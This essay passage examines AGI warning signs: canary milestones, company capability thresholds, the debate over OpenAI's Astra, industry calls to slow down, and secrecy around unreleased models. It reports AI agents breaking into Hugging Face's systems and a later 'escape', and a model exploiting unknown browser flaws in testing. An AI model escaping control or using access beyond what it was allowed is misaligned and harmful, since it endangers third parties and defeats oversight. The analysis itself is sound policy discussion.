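*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a three-step method for finding early warning signs in AI. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first. The equivalent for AI is a milestone that comes well before a large change and makes many other advances possible.

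1. Experts list the milestones that would lead to the event in question, such as AI that can do every task better than people.
2. They draw a diagram of which milestones depend on which others.
3. They choose as canaries the milestones on which many others depend.

Suppose the experts think that learning from very few examples would help AI use language, operate robots, run experiments and plan, while better vision would help only with robots. Learning from few examples would then be the early warning sign, even if better vision would impress the public more.

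The method addresses a weakness of expert surveys, which collect dates but not what would change anyone's mind. Cremer and Whittlestone also meant the canaries to start a public debate in which citizens as well as developers would decide what to do. Such a debate is much closer to Grace's gradual process than to an evacuation.

However, a canary works only for a route that the experts have drawn. Cremer and Whittlestone give the training of many-layered networks as a past example of a canary, since it led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech understanding. Few experts would have put it at the centre of a diagram beforehand, and hardly anyone in 2015 would have drawn an arrow from next-word prediction to hacking. The method also fails if a company or an army reaches the milestone and keeps it secret.

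Some proposed warning signs, or canaries, can now be checked. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article that named three: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversational systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots now answer complex queries every day. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities but can't go everywhere, so it is debatable whether the second sign has appeared. As for AI that formulates its own learning problems, OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities.

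The chatbots were the clearest of the three signs, and many experts responded by forecasting that machine intelligence would arrive sooner. But the article's warning sign was meant to show when people should start paying serious attention to the dangers of AGI, and people still did not agree on whether that time had come.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have another kind of alarm in their safety policies, which describe dangerous abilities in advance and the safeguards the companies will apply if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

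OpenAI has already identified a warning sign of this kind in its own models. In February 2026 it treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High in cybersecurity capability, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September, about seven months after the first classification, it decided that Astra was. During testing, Astra had found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. OpenAI restricted the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users.

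Thresholds have several of the features that Grace attributed to working alarms. People set them in advance, so nobody has to seem panicky when a model crosses one. They also give cautious staff something to point to, and they have consequences attached. But they cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to list, and a model could be generally intelligent without being unusually capable in any of those areas.

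The company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and can change what happens when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to stop development if it lacks adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A threshold is a less reliable warning than the published policy suggests if the company can ignore it whenever its competitors keep going.

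OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a clause that AGI would trigger, but the companies have replaced it with a fixed term, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu.

### The argument over Astra

The reaction to OpenAI's launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 is a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim that warning signs remain open to dispute. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about the time of the launch, and perhaps to Astra itself. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

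Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes the verdicts of the research firm Forrester and the AGI Society.

| Who | What they relied on | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | No definition or further evidence | AGI has arrived |
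| Forrester | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | An early, "competent" AGI that needs close supervision |
| ARC Prize | Unfamiliar games with fixed rules | Meaningful progress, but no claim that it is AGI |
| AGI Society | A review of the published evidence | Not shown to be AGI |
| Marcus | Conventional definitions of AGI | Falls short |

Part of the disagreement is about what "artificial general intelligence" means. Huxiu counts four incompatible definitions in use: economic value at OpenAI, efficient learning for François Chollet, a profile of mental abilities at Google DeepMind, and speeding up research at Anthropic. A model can meet one and fail another. Yudkowsky took part in the email discussions in which researchers chose the term around 2001, so he had watched this problem from the beginning.

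The measurements were also open to dispute. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the surrounding software. Huxiu reports that it could do 12 hours of work alone at 50 per cent reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. According to Live Science, it scored 61 on a widely used combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis, no better than its predecessor. But when Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the index on 7 September, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

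OpenAI added to the confusion by changing some of its published figures. A draft for journalists gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, but the launch page gave 99.9. The company also halved the model's reported rate of made-up answers, then restored the original number. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers attributed such shifts to developers rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the best result.

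Huxiu argues that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived proves that it has not, because its arrival would end the dispute. That assumes everybody will recognise AGI at some point. According to Diario TI, Brockman told an interviewer that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had originally imagined had not come. It may never come if ability grows unevenly, with a model far ahead of people at mathematics but still behind them at running a shop. People could still be disputing the date of AGI's arrival long after machines had taken over most intellectual work.

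### The calls to slow down

Public concern has grown faster than Yudkowsky expected and has come largely from inside the industry. AI company staff signed an open letter in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, the news agency ANI reported that month. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

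By 14 September, President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios (September 2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the warning signs of AGI. The two objections he gave as examples, that no AI writes papers or holds a sensible conversation, are out of date, and critics such as Marcus now have others. But people would also argue about the signs if AGI were fifty years away, so the dispute doesn't show whether it is near.

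He wrongly expected the heads of leading laboratories to ridicule the worry, but two of the most prominent were asking for a slower pace. By 2026, people could say that AGI might be two years away with little risk of embarrassment.

Grace's account fits the sequence of events better. Some people spoke up early and others joined them, until a chief executive could publicly agree with his main rival. She also predicted that concerns tend to become signs of political allegiance, after which people on one side lose nothing by voicing them and people on the other gain by dismissing them. Trump's response fits that pattern, although his signing of the accord complicates it.

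It is harder to say whether the concern produced enough action, and the commenter's objection to Grace still has force here. OpenAI took the firmest steps. It paused some training in August after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After another escape in September, it paused more training and dropped plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was responding to accidents with its own models, not to any general sign that AGI was near.

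Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace gave much weight to competition, which seems to have been the larger obstacle in 2026. Suppose two companies can each slow down or carry on. Each values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 1 if both carry on, and 0 if it slows down alone. If carrying on while the other slows down is worth 2, each will slow down once it is confident that the other will, so an alarm that both can hear might be enough. If it is worth 4, each does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so common knowledge of the danger makes no difference.

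Under Anthropic's new policy, the company will pause only if it has a lead, which suggests that it fears something like the second case. Amodei's proposal for coordination is meant to turn that case into the first, which would require companies to be able to check on one another.

METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic is the closest thing to an alarm since then. It changed the views of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* when the companies' own claims had not, mainly because METR wrote it, as one would expect from Grace's account. But it did not convince everyone.

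### What insiders know first

Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed few matters most when they work in secret. The leading AI companies are less secretive than the Manhattan Project was, because they sell models that anyone can test. But they use new models internally before releasing them. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model that a company keeps to itself for eight months has about four times the horizon of any model outsiders can test. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the same delay produces a sixteenfold gap.

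Outsiders got an unusual view of this gap on 6 October 2026. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, which other people can check without access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

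The manuscripts are good evidence that the model can do original mathematics, but much poorer evidence of how often it can. To judge that, readers need to know how many problems it failed to solve, and how much help and computing each success took. The manuscripts also include only what OpenAI chose to publish. Someone inside the company could have seen the model's results on programming or AI research, which matter more for an intelligence explosion.

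Slowing down releases can make warning signs harder for outsiders to recognise. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept a possibly dangerous model away from the public, but it also left ARC Prize and other independent testers without a released version to examine. Pausing releases while training continues widens the gap between insiders and outsiders, whereas pausing training gives outsiders time to catch up with what exists.

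Amodei's first proposal, to put outside evaluators inside the companies, addresses this. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could see unreleased models, failed runs and the companies' own measurements of how much AI speeds up their work. They could also notice if staff began handing important decisions to a model, which no benchmark would detect.

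METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which began before Amodei's essay appeared, is the nearest thing to a trial of the idea. METR learned things it could not have learned from public models, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published report. When an evaluator knows more than it can publish, the public still has to decide whether to trust its summary. Companies can also withdraw evaluators' access.

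Laws can require companies to disclose information they would rather withhold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and developers had to register from November. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so someone outside the company should hear about the most dangerous systems. But a company has to publish a report on a model only when it releases the model.
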